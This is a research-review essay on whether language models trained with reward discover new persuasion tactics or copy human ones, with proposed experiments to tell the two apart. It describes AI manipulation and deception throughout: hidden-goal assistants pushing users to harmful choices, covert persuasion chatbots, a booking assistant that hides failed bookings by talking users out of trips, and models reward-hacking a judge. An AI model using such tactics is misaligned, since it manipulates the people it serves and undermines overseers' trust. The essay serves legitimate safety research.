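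Researchers told the models in the political experiments to provide information because that had worked best in an earlier study, so the models did not discover for themselves that facts persuade. The earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared eight instructions in three large experiments in Britain. Most of the instructions came from research on how people persuade each other. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known human strategies, appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing, each did worse than that basic instruction.

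People picked a strategy from a human list, and the models carried it out very well. The 2026 experiments did not train any model or compare one with its base model, so they can't show what tactics a model would find if guided only by a reward.

### Models trained to persuade

The 2025 study did use a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose one. For two Llama models that the team had tuned only for ordinary chat, this selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points. The models also made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

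For single replies, this method can only amplify tactics the persuading model already had, because the model did not change and could already produce every reply within a dozen or so tries. With 12 candidates, a tactic that appeared in 1% of its replies could rise to about 11% at most.

The case is less clear for whole conversations, which lasted seven turns on average. Without the selection, a model would match the best of 12 replies at every turn only once in tens of millions of conversations. Selection could therefore have produced an unusual sequence of ordinary replies, which would be recombination. The researchers measured the number and accuracy of claims, which would not reveal such a sequence.

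They also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, but this did not clearly make them more persuasive. Telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information did not help either, though this was a weak test of whether lying works because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

OpenAI's own training produced a larger change. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the two versions differed only in the training that followed pre-training. OpenAI's methods are not public, so we can't tell whether human approval was responsible, or whether the newer version did anything besides supply more claims.

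Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, let a model learn from its own attempts. They based their setup on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone can sway a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose a listener thinks a proposal has a 30% chance of working and will back it only if the chance is at least 50%. The persuader designs a test that always passes a proposal that would work, but also passes three in seven of those that wouldn't. A pass then means a 50% chance of success:

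0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

The proposal passes 60% of the time, twice as often as it would work. The persuader has told no lies, and the listener knows exactly how the test operates. A persuader can therefore become much more effective just by selecting information.

The persuader was a small, already tuned Llama model, and a larger Llama model played the listener. The reward was the rise in the listener's support for a claim on a seven-point scale. Over three rounds of argument, the average rise grew from 0.21 points before training to 0.38 after it. With a single message, the effect stayed close to zero. The trained model also did better against two other listener models, so it had not just learned the quirks of the listener it trained with.

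Cheng and You say that the trained model learned to include more information and to calibrate its claims better, and they illustrate this with sample transcripts. They also had a language model sort the messages of many models, large and small, by a list of human persuasion strategies. The most common strategies were evidence, credibility and impact. Like other catalogues of tactics, this list could not reveal a tactic that wasn't on it. The listener was a program, as in the simulated contests for customers and voters, so the training could not have found a weakness that only people have.

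Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested how training affects a model's ability to persuade people. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 that rarely refused requests and trained it on conspiracy websites until it would comply with instructions to persuade. They then trained it to imitate arguments from an Anthropic collection, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other. After the training, they had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny.

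The arguments written after the imitation stage changed attitudes about 74% more than those written after the conspiracy stage, a modest difference (d = 0.30). Learning from the pairs added almost nothing (d = 0.03). GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, even though it had instructions to persuade and information about each reader. The researchers measured only how far attitudes moved, so the results contain no evidence of new tactics or changes in the old ones.

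In this study imitation helped and reward did not, the reverse of the 2025 result. The models' starting points may explain the difference. A model just trained on conspiracy websites has a lot to learn from competent arguments. The pairs, however, came from the same collection that the model had just learned to imitate, so they offered little new information. Dalmiere and colleagues add that failing to find a difference does not prove that the last stage had no effect.

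More importantly for the question of discovery, neither study let a model explore. One selected among replies that an unchanged model had written, and the other trained a model on a fixed set of arguments. Only Cheng and You rewarded a model for its own new attempts, and they used a simulated listener. The three studies identified no new tactics, but they were not well suited to finding any.

### Hidden goals and covert persuasion

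If models needed to learn special tactics to manipulate people, giving them a list of such tactics should make them better at it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 participants and hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI, and rated them again. The table shows how often they switched to a harmful option.

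| The AI's instructions | Money | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Help the user | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Pursue a hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Pursue a hidden goal, with a list of established tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives somewhat different figures for money (35.8% for the helpful AI and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal), but the pattern is the same. The list of tactics gave no advantage. The model may already have been able to use the tactics and done so once it had a hidden goal. Or the choice of tactic may matter little when people trust the adviser, as most participants rated the manipulative versions as helpful.

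Sabour and colleagues also looked at replies that fell outside their list of tactics, which few other researchers have done. When the AI had the list, these replies made up 1.4% of the total in the money scenarios and 2.9% in the emotional ones. Most of them reassured users or reinforced their existing beliefs, neither of which is a new tactic. But an AI with a list of tactics will tend to use it, so the replies of the AI that had only a goal would be a better place to look for unfamiliar ones, although that AI was also following instructions and had not learned from reward.

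AI persuasion has shown strong effects in experiments but no obvious effects elsewhere yet. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports no evidence of it in the wild, even though any campaign or intelligence agency can use the technology. That is weak grounds for confidence, since successful covert persuasion would be hard to see, but a field experiment suggests one reason for the gap.

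In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

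Hiding the argument may not account for the whole 20-fold difference, because the open conversation was about the policy from beginning to end, while the covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, which may not have happened often. Its designers had also decided in advance how it would persuade. Rewarding a chatbot for changing people's views could teach it to steer conversations toward the topic, but this experiment did not test that.

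## Experiments that could separate copying from discovery

Nobody seems to have rewarded a model for influencing people and then traced the tactic it learned back to a source. Six kinds of experiment could help distinguish copying from discovery. Researchers have run parts of most of them, usually on behaviors other than influence, and the rest are proposals.

One tactic can serve as a test case for all six. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant that learned, among other things, to talk users out of a trip when the booking had failed. The tactic exploits a common weakness, people's doubts about their plans. Its means is dwelling on a drawback, and its trigger is an error the user can't see.

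Some of the doubts came from the users themselves. In one opening, the user wants to surprise their parents with tickets to the musical Hamilton but worries that the rap-style songs will confuse them. In another, the user is keen on Bali but worries about the monkeys at its temples. An assistant can steer such users away without inventing a drawback, so some of the tactic may have come from the prompts.

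### Sampling the base model

The most direct check is to give the starting model the same openings and failed bookings, sample many replies, and count how many steer the user away. This applies the idea behind pass@k to a tactic instead of a correct answer. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through feedback training, so researchers should also sample the raw pre-trained version.

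If a share p of replies contain the tactic, the chance that N independent replies all lack it is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If a tactic appears in a fraction p of replies, the chance that N replies contain no example of it falls to 5% when pN is about 3. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once therefore requires about 3/p replies, or 30,000 for a tactic that appears once in 10,000. If N replies contain no example, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N, but we can't conclude that it is zero.

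In each round of training, Williams and colleagues sampled 160 starting situations per environment and ran one conversation from each. A type of reply that the model gives about 2% of the time has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 160 conversations. Rarer replies can appear by luck or over several rounds, but if the model learned a tactic quickly, a few thousand replies from the starting model should contain at least a mild version of it.

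If the starting model already discourages some trips after an error, training amplified the tactic. If it sometimes raises doubts about trips but always reports errors plainly, training recombined a familiar tactic with a new trigger. If it never discourages anyone in 30,000 replies, discovery becomes a serious possibility. Each error message also includes an instruction not to suggest a booking. Researchers should repeat the count without it, since they might otherwise mistake following that instruction for steering the user away from a trip.

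The count can mislead because a person can't read 30,000 replies, and an automated grader makes mistakes. Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, and the grader wrongly flags one reply in 1,000. A sample of 30,000 then contains about three real examples and 30 false alarms, so a person has to check every reply the grader flags. If the grader also misses half of the real examples, finding none in N replies only shows that the rate is below 6/N.

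The result also depends on the prompt, since a tactic can be common with one prompt and missing with another. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained booking model to write out its reasoning first, it stopped making up booking details, though it still did not mention the error.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a way to handle some of this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each prompt produces an unwanted behavior, such as help with dangerous chemistry. The highest probabilities in a set of prompts grow predictably as the set gets larger, so a small test can forecast the highest probabilities in a set up to 1,000 times as large. If the method also works for influence, researchers could test a few thousand conversation openings to forecast the highest probability of steering among several million.

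Researchers can also ask how likely the starting model was to write the trained model's replies. A low probability means little by itself, because a long reply can be worded in so many ways that any particular version is improbable. The useful quantity is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the same reply. Averaged over the trained model's replies, it gives an estimate of how often the starting model uses the tactic:

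starting model's rate = average of (tactic × starting model's probability / trained model's probability)

Here "tactic" is 1 if the reply steers the user away and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained model steers in half of its replies, and that the starting model gives each of those replies a probability 22,000 times lower. The starting model's rate is then about one in 44,000, so detecting the tactic by sampling would take about 130,000 replies. The estimate will often be too low because it can miss wordings the trained model no longer uses, so researchers should first check the method on a tactic common enough to count directly.

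Zhai and colleagues used the starting model's probabilities to see which part of their search agent's behavior training had changed. In 200 successful searches, the trained agent's search terms were fairly predictable from those probabilities, with each token about as hard to predict as a choice between two equally likely options. Tokens in the reasoning between searches were harder to predict, equivalent to a choice among about three, so the reasoning had changed more than the search terms.

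In their results, about 84% of the trained agent's search sequences never appeared in the starting model's 64 tries at the same question. That percentage alone isn't evidence of discovery, because the starting model produced about 40 different sequences in those 64 tries, and another 64 would probably also contain many new ones. A count of new tactics should likewise be compared with the number that appear in a second sample from the starting model but not in the first.

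Among studies of influence, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* comes closest to this design. Before any reward training, an automated judge found lies in 30% of the conversations that a small Llama model held with customers who were owed a particular outcome. At that rate, about nine conversations are enough to see a lie. But lying is a broad category, and nobody seems to have published a large count for a particular tactic such as steering.

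### Searching the training text

If a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for the tactic. Meta has not released Llama 3's training data, so researchers would first have to repeat the booking experiment with an open-data model such as OLMo. They would also need to search the demonstrations and preference comparisons, since a contractor may have written an example of the tactic that isn't on the web.

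*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that takes seconds to find word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data, which can run to trillions of tokens. But exact matches are a poor guide to tactics, because the same words can serve different purposes. Williams and colleagues illustrate steering with the question "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?", which a model uses to hide a failed booking. The web must contain the first half of that sentence many times, mostly written by people with no such motive.

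Exact matching can also miss the true source if the model has changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables and functions. For passages of more than 15 tokens, the tool ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, which compares many small fingerprints of the text. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents share. A model that learned to warn travelers about snow in New York would break up the match in the same way if it warned them about rain in Lisbon.

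*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that the tool merges all overlapping matches, so it can return a match for a passage that appears nowhere in the data. The paper's own tool, SimpleTrace, merges matches only if the data contains the joined passage. False merges matter for claims about novelty because they make recombination look like copying.

A search by meaning would suit tactics better, but this is still a proposal. Researchers could narrow the data with keywords such as "sold out" and "no longer available", then have a language model record the weakness, means and trigger in each passage. To measure how much the search misses, they could write 100 short scenes that contain the tactic in varied wording and hide them in the data. If the search finds only 60 of the 100, failing to find a human example is weak evidence that the data contains none.

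If a search of the human data found a scene in which a hotel clerk conceals that the hotel is full and warns the guest about the town's drains, that would show the tactic is in the data. If it found some clerks who conceal mistakes and others who criticize the town, but none who do both, that would suggest the model recombined existing tactics. If it found almost all of the test scenes hidden in the data but no real ones, that would be good evidence that the tactic is absent.

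The design can mislead mainly because finding the scene would not prove that the model learned from it. Data attribution is meant to address this by estimating how much each training document changed the probability of an output. The ideal test would be to retrain the model without the document, but repeating that for billions of documents is impractical, so researchers use approximations. These may attribute the output to documents about New York or the weather instead of documents about steering.

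No published search of this kind seems to cover an influence tactic. A good search for steering would probably find examples, since sellers often have something to hide about what they can supply.

### Removing the tactic from pre-training

A stronger test is to train two models from scratch, one on text that includes descriptions and examples of steering and the other on the same text with that material removed, then train both further with the same reward. If only the model that saw the examples learns to steer, it probably relied on them. If both learn equally fast, the examples were unnecessary, and the model that never saw them either assembled the tactic from other material or discovered it.

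Nobody seems to have done this with an influence tactic, but filtering has worked for factual knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pre-training data. The model still did significantly worse on a biology test than an unfiltered one after both had practiced that type of test, so it seems to have actually lacked the knowledge.

Examples of steering are much harder to remove from training data than biology text because a single exchange in a long novel can contain one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which used medical knowledge as its test case, found that models can learn from short passages inside documents. A filter that removes whole documents must discard a lot of harmless text to catch them, so the paper proposes filtering individual tokens. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) warns that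 removing deceptive patterns from pre-training data is often prohibitively costly at scale.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered text to change a model's behavior instead of its knowledge. The researchers trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of other material, and for some models they removed discussion of AI from the data. Filtering reduced misaligned behavior, but not on questions drawn from textbooks, where the filtered and unfiltered models both had a misalignment rate of 40%. Adding many examples of well-behaved AI systems lowered that rate to 6%. So a filter may remove one source of a behavior and leave others in place.

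A cutoff date is a simpler filter. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model, talkie, on text up to the end of 1930. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on web text, which is the kind of comparison this design needs.

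Information from after a model's cutoff can easily leak into its training data. Facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany reached Talkie, probably through modern introductions, footnotes or wrongly dated documents. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from their data. They also built the answers in their demonstrations from old documents, using only words in the source passage and a short list of function words. To check for leaks, they measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events, and it was lower for events after the cutoff.

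The training data for a model with a 1913 cutoff shouldn't mention software errors, but it includes many accounts of dishonest innkeepers. Historical models are therefore better suited to testing tactics that depend on recent technology than to testing steering, examples of which would have to be filtered out separately.

Talkie's training included something close to the second half of this design. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's replies, and after reinforcement learning an earlier version was "speaking in listicles." Reinforcement learning more likely amplified a habit the model already had than introduced a modern one from the judge, because the team had also tuned the model on cookbooks and manuals, which are full of lists.

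If examples of steering slip through the filter, a copied tactic can look like a discovery. Conversely, a tactic that the model could have discovered may look like one it must copy, if the filtered model fails to learn steering only because filtering made it worse at conversation in general. Comparing it with a third model, trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed, would guard against this second mistake. Researchers should also sample the filtered model before giving it any reward, since the filter has failed if the model already steers.

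A cheaper version, also a proposal, would use an invented world, like the text puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues. Researchers could train small models on simple conversations between clerks and travelers, with steering in 1%, 0.01%, or none of them.

### Planting a weakness that no text describes

Researchers can invent a weakness to be sure that no human has described it. Suppose simulated travelers ignore warnings about weather, cost and crowds, but drop a trip if the assistant's reply mentions footwear. The researchers draw this rule at random from a long list, write it into the program that produces the ratings, and don't tell the model about it. They then check whether the trained assistant starts mentioning footwear after a failed booking.

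A second group of travelers with a different random rule would serve as a control. If each assistant learns only the rule of its own travelers, it must have learned that rule from the reward. But if the starting model already mentions shoes in one reply in 500, training has only amplified an existing kind of reply, which would not count as discovery.

The most useful version would therefore plant many rules. The starting model would satisfy some by accident once in 100 replies and others less than once in a million. Some versions could give partial credit for replies that come close. The results would show how rare an influence tactic can be before training fails to find it. If training reliably found tactics that never appeared in large samples of the starting model's replies, that would demonstrate that discovery is possible in practice.

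Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest equivalent in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using an automated judge instead of simulated users. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a reply contained a planted feature, and kept the original score as a separate measure of quality. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. For each feature, they trained a small Qwen model on following instructions and on answering health questions.

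The model learned to exploit the judge in six of the eight cases. It began to exploit blessings on health questions at about step 68 of training, but self-praise on instructions only at about step 478. It learned to exploit features sooner when they tended to accompany good answers. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, so the reward for quality discouraged self-praise.

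Wang and colleagues suspect that the model missed the other two features because they were rare in those tasks, and that longer training might have found them. Researchers can therefore conclude little from a model's failure to find a planted weakness unless they know how often the starting model's answers already contain the feature that exploits it. The features also came from a published list of judges' biases, so the experiment did not test whether a model can find weaknesses that no one has described. Williams and colleagues planted an arbitrary cue in their favorite-color experiment, but the weakness it pointed to was the ordinary wish for approval.

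Even a complete success would not show whether people have weaknesses that no one has described. The design measures what training can find, and a planted rule may be much easier to find than a real one because it works every time.

### Following the tactic through training

Researchers can also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and sample each one with the same prompts. For the booking tactic, they would count replies that raise a doubt about the trip, replies that leave out the error, and replies that do both.

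If the combination is present from the start and becomes more common without changing much, training amplified it. If early checkpoints use both parts but never together, and the combination spreads later, training recombined them. A discovery would involve a part that no earlier checkpoint had used, such as a new way of discouraging travelers.

Under ideal training, a tactic's odds grow by a steady factor, which can look like a sudden jump when plotted as a percentage. Researchers should therefore plot the log odds, where the same growth is a straight line from the first checkpoint.

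Small samples can also make an existing tactic look new, and this is the main way the design misleads. With 160 conversations per checkpoint, researchers could easily miss a form of the tactic that appears in 1% of replies and conclude that it had no precursor. Sampling 30,000 replies from each of 20 checkpoints would take 600,000 replies. Researchers would need fewer if they found the first checkpoint that clearly steers users away and then sampled heavily just before it.

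The training logs may help even more, since they contain the conversations that earned reward. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads such logs, without access to the planted feature, and estimates when the model began to exploit it. The better of its two versions was off by an average of 20 steps across six runs. To study steering, a similar agent could search for the first few discouraging replies that users rated highly, which would show what behavior was available for training to reinforce.

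Li and Liu suggest that before crediting reward training with something new, researchers should train the starting model to imitate the best of its own replies. If one round of this produces as much steering as reward training, selection among existing replies is enough to explain the steering. Williams and colleagues tried an imitation-based method, but they ran it for many rounds, so most of the replies came from models that had already changed. A run in which users can see the error, much like the correctness control in Wen and colleagues' study, would also show whether steering depends on the error being hidden.

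Williams and colleagues used part of this design to study influence. As training went on, they tracked how often their booking model lied, mentioned the error or steered users away. They did not track the parts of each tactic, so we can't tell amplification from recombination in their curves.

### Blind sorting and tests on people

The last design is also a proposal in this form. Experts in sales, fraud and negotiation would read a shuffled set of conversations from the trained model, the starting model and human booking agents, without knowing which was which. They would assign each reply to a tactic in a catalogue, to "no tactic," or to "a tactic not listed here."

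If the experts recognize steering as something that booking agents do, the tactic has a human precedent. If they often choose the last option for the trained model and rarely for the others, the trained model's replies are worth examining more closely. The human conversations provide a baseline, which is needed because every catalogue has gaps. If experts couldn't place 4% of the human replies and 5% of the trained model's, the model's unplaced replies would not be evidence of anything new.

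Experts may also guess which replies came from a model and search those more closely for anything strange. Rewriting all the conversations in one style would hide their origin, but might also remove the tactic. A safer check is to ask the experts to guess the sources after they finish sorting, then test whether those guesses predict how they sorted.

An unlisted tactic might also have no effect, so the next step is to test it on consenting participants. One group would receive a reply containing the tactic, and another would receive the same reply without it. Length and speed would be held equal, as in the debate experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If the tactic raised the share of people who drop a plan from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

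To test steering, researchers could ask participants to plan an imaginary weekend trip with play money. The booking would fail, and the assistant would either report the error or talk them out of the trip. Participants' ratings of the assistant would show whether real people reward steering, which experiments with simulated users could not test.

Akbulut and colleagues show how to run such studies responsibly. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised their work, and they kept the stakes low because they consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. Afterward, participants watched a video, read an explanation and took a quiz to confirm they had understood. But neither this study nor Sabour and colleagues' study tested a model that had learned its tactics from reward.

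Researchers using this design could wrongly conclude that a tactic is new just because it is unlisted and effective. Only sampling and searching can show whether the model could have got the tactic from somewhere else.

The verdicts below are predictions for the booking tactic, not results.

| Design | Likely verdict on steering | Closest work so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the base model | Amplification, if mild versions turn up after errors; otherwise recombination | *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* measured lies before training | No large count for a specific tactic |
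| Search the training text | Human examples probably exist | *OLMoTrace* finds exact matches | No search by meaning, and Llama 3's data is not public |
| Filter pre-training | Steering probably survives, because its parts are so common | *Alignment Pretraining* removed text about AI; Levine and colleagues used a cutoff date | Nobody has removed an influence tactic and then applied the reward |
| Plant a weakness | None on steering itself, only on whether training can find an undescribed weakness | Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge | No undescribed weakness and no simulated users |
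| Follow checkpoints | Growth from mild doubts, some supplied by the user | Williams and colleagues tracked overall rates | No record of the separate parts |
| Sort blind, then test on people | Experts recognize it | Akbulut and colleagues tested known tactics on people | No test of unlisted tactics from a model trained on reward |
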